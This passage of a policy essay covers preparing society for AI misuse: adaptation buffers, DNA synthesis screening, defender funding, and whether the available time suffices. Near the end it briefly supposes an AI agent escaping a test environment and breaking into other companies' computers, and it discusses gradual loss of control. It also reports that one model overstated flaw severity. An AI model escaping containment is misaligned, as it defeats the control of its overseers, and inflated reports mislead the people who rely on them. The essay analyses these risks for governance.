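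### Toner's adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, asks how much society could prepare before a capability spreads. Toner accepts that AI could soon help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that one attack could be catastrophic. But Toner rejects the conclusion that such models should be kept out of most people's hands indefinitely, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently defended.

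Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner argues that falling costs make it harder over time to restrict any given AI capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

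Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer starts when people can clearly forecast that AI will soon have a particular dangerous ability, and ends when that ability is widely available. It can therefore be longer than a head start, which begins only when defenders can use the first model that has the ability. If *F* is the time from the forecast to that moment and *H* is the head start, the buffer is

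*F* + *H*.

More followers shorten the head start (*H*) but don't change how far ahead a capability is forecast (*F*). In the earlier illustration, going from four followers to twelve cut the head start from three months to one. With a forecast six months ahead, the total buffer would fall only from nine months to seven. Forecasting therefore becomes more valuable as developers multiply, but it is unreliable. Z.ai was surprised by how quickly its own model learned to hack, and *F* is zero when a capability comes as a surprise.

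For cyberattacks, Toner suggests using the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch. Most of the measures don't depend on having a better AI model than the attacker.

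Toner also wants to lengthen buffers through better forecasts and limited delays before a new ability becomes freely available. The argument covers only misuse. Societies have often had to adapt to criminals with better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that they could adapt to those. Even for misuse, Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

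### Resilience or limits on spread?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for resilience in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are wary of restrictions that act on predicted harm, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal process of making law. They argue that the more of these features a restriction has, the stronger its justification should be. They also consider restrictions brittle, because protection depends on a single barrier. If a breakthrough makes dangerous models cheap to train, a society that relied on that barrier will have few other defenses.

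Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

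The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer finds a flaw and leaves most of the attack to a human expert, whereas GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks within two days. Attackers can also adopt a new tool faster than a hospital, which needs a budget, a contract and a quiet period to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point, and agree that restricting advanced models may help in the short run. They estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most.

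The value of a few extra months depends on how people use them. Suppose a region's hospitals install new protections at a steady pace and need 12 months to finish. If attackers get an equivalent model after 5 months, 58% of the hospitals will still be unprotected, and the average hospital will spend about two months exposed. The table shows what happens if governments delay the attackers by two months, or if the hospitals work twice as fast.

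| | Unprotected when attackers get the model | Average exposure per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5-month head start, 12 months to finish | 58% | 2.0 months |
| 7-month head start, 12 months to finish | 42% | 1.0 month |
| 5-month head start, 6 months to finish | 17% | 2.5 days |

The delay halves exposure, so it is useful even though most of the work remains. Working faster cuts exposure by 96%. If nobody is installing anything, the delay only postpones the attacks.

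The two sides disagree less than the slogans suggest. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that export controls gain a limited amount of time, and that the main question is how to use it. The remaining disagreement is over whether a temporary limit would stay temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new model would bring demands for stronger controls, and ask supporters to say where they would stop. A fair answer is a limit that ends on a fixed date unless officials make a new case for it, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments may still prefer restrictions. A president can order a company to hold back a model, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and many agencies working together.

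### Why biology takes longer than software

A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of computers, often within about two months, but physical defences cannot be copied and distributed this way. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time and built on years of earlier research, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Hospitals can add beds fairly quickly, but training a nurse takes several years and training a specialist doctor takes about a decade.

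Gene-synthesis screening shows how slowly even a cheap measure can spread. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and verify the customer's identity. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations had written screening software by the mid-2000s, but using it was voluntary.

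On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on screening synthetic DNA. It was 15 months late and takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and report suspicious ones. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

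The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes specialists who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that somebody could split an order among several suppliers in pieces too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that a pathogen can be altered without synthesising its DNA. The agency that has to write the standards and test the screening systems also has no guaranteed funding for that work.

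AI makes screening harder because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles the known sequence. Screening companies have updated their programs in response. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of these updated programs on redesigned sequences cut into fragments. Two reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, report that screening whole genes is no longer enough on its own, because new methods can assemble genomes from very short pieces. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

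Screening has the same weakness as safeguards on AI models, since a buyer can look for the least careful supplier. Monrad and colleagues at the non-profit Sentinel Bio want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep buyers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screen and nine in ten of those catch a dangerous order, an order placed with a random supplier has a 72% chance of being caught. A buyer who needs three orders and picks suppliers at random has about a 2% chance of getting them all, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can get all three every time.

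A law covering every supplier would close much of this gap, and both houses of Congress have bills that could do it. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the work on another industry, but the DNA company leaders support it even though their companies would have to do the work. Foreign suppliers might also adopt American standards to keep their American customers (Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

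### What governments and developers have paid for

Spending on preparation grew quickly in 2026. Much of it came from AI developers, and much of what they gave was access to their own models.

| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Meant for use by about March 2027 |
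| AI resilience grants | OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | First grants close to final in mid-2026 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | British government | £100 million | No director, site or start date announced |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits, access and support | Promised in October |

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) prioritises water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks and others with little money for security. By September, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the company's Daybreak models. If 20,000 organisations shared the $1 billion of help equally, each would get $50,000 worth, which buys a lot of scanning but wouldn't pay a security specialist's salary for a year.

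Defenders also need scanning less than they need help fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed. By September, Anthropic had recorded 26,153 possible flaws under Project Glasswing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 of them marked as fixed in the company's public ledger, although its dashboard showed 421. The model also overstated how severe the flaws were. It rated 91.5% of one set as critical or high in severity, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic has said that it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed, and OpenAI's programme includes hands-on help with repairs.

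*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British lab will start by trying to detect new biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Model credits are useful for designing a vaccine, but they can't pay for a factory or a clinical trial. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation will favour measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Their great advantage over vaccines is that people can put them in place before anyone knows what the next pathogen is. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but hasn't said how much will go to each.

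Governments have also begun to work on avoidance. In November, the FBI started a programme called Countershift to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*).

### Is there enough time to prepare?

Preparation is complete when a capability spreads only if the head start is longer than the time needed to prepare. Where people can act on a forecast, the whole buffer counts, so the condition becomes

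*F* + *H* > *P*,

where *P* runs from the decision to act until the last important user has protection. The table applies this to threats for which there is at least some evidence.

| Threat | Time available | Time to prepare | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software with paid staff and automatic updates | 143 days after Mythos Preview | About 2 months per flaw | Mostly |
| Flaws in software that volunteers maintain | The same | Over 7 months for most reported flaws | No |
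| Attacks on small hospitals | The same | Weeks to months for backups and drills, years for old devices | Only for recovery |
| Weaknesses in common cryptography | Perhaps 4 to 7 months | Up to 7 months for Anthropic and OpenAI, longer for most others | Barely, for a few |
| AI help with known pathogens | About 6 months | Over 2½ years for DNA screening | No |

Well-staffed software companies should do even better once they have worked through the old flaws in their code, because they can then check new code with the best available model before releasing it. They still have to get fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

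In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer had begun. It had ended by August, when open-weight models nearly matched OpenAI's best closed model on the company's biology test. Such attacks haven't become easy, because attackers still need materials, equipment and skill. DNA screening is meant to make the materials harder to get, but American screening rules won't take full effect until October 2027.

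Governments should start on defences that take a long time to build before they have a clear forecast. Stockpiles, spare hospital capacity and disease monitoring would also be useful in a natural epidemic, so a government that buys them too early wastes little.

### Harms that preparation can't contain

Adaptation works best when harm adds up attack by attack. If hospitals stop half of all ransomware attacks, they prevent roughly half the harm. But a single release of an engineered virus could spread around the world. If people make 20 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success within ten years is 87%. Halving each attempt's chance lowers that only to 63%. Avoidance and defence therefore have to be extremely good, or remedy has to stop an outbreak after it has started. Both AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist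 attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

Some harms can't be remedied. A hospital can restore locked records from a backup, but it can't take back copies that thieves have sold, and compensation doesn't bring back a patient who died while the network was down. Bernardi and colleagues worry most about harm that becomes permanent if nobody stops it early. In these cases, society can't go through the cycle again and apply what it learned the first time, so the case for delaying the capability is stronger than for ordinary cybercrime.

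A buffer can also end without warning. Toner mentions that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai did something close to this when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through further training alone. Nobody can withdraw the older model, so defenders who plan for the current abilities of open-weight models may be underprepared.

Loss of control is the hardest case. Ordinary security helps somewhat, since an AI agent that escapes from a test environment exploits the same kinds of flaws as a criminal to get into other companies' computers. For a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI, Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles, requiring human approval, protecting whistleblowers and removing AI systems that make bad decisions. All of these measures depend on people still being able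 to recognise and overrule bad decisions.
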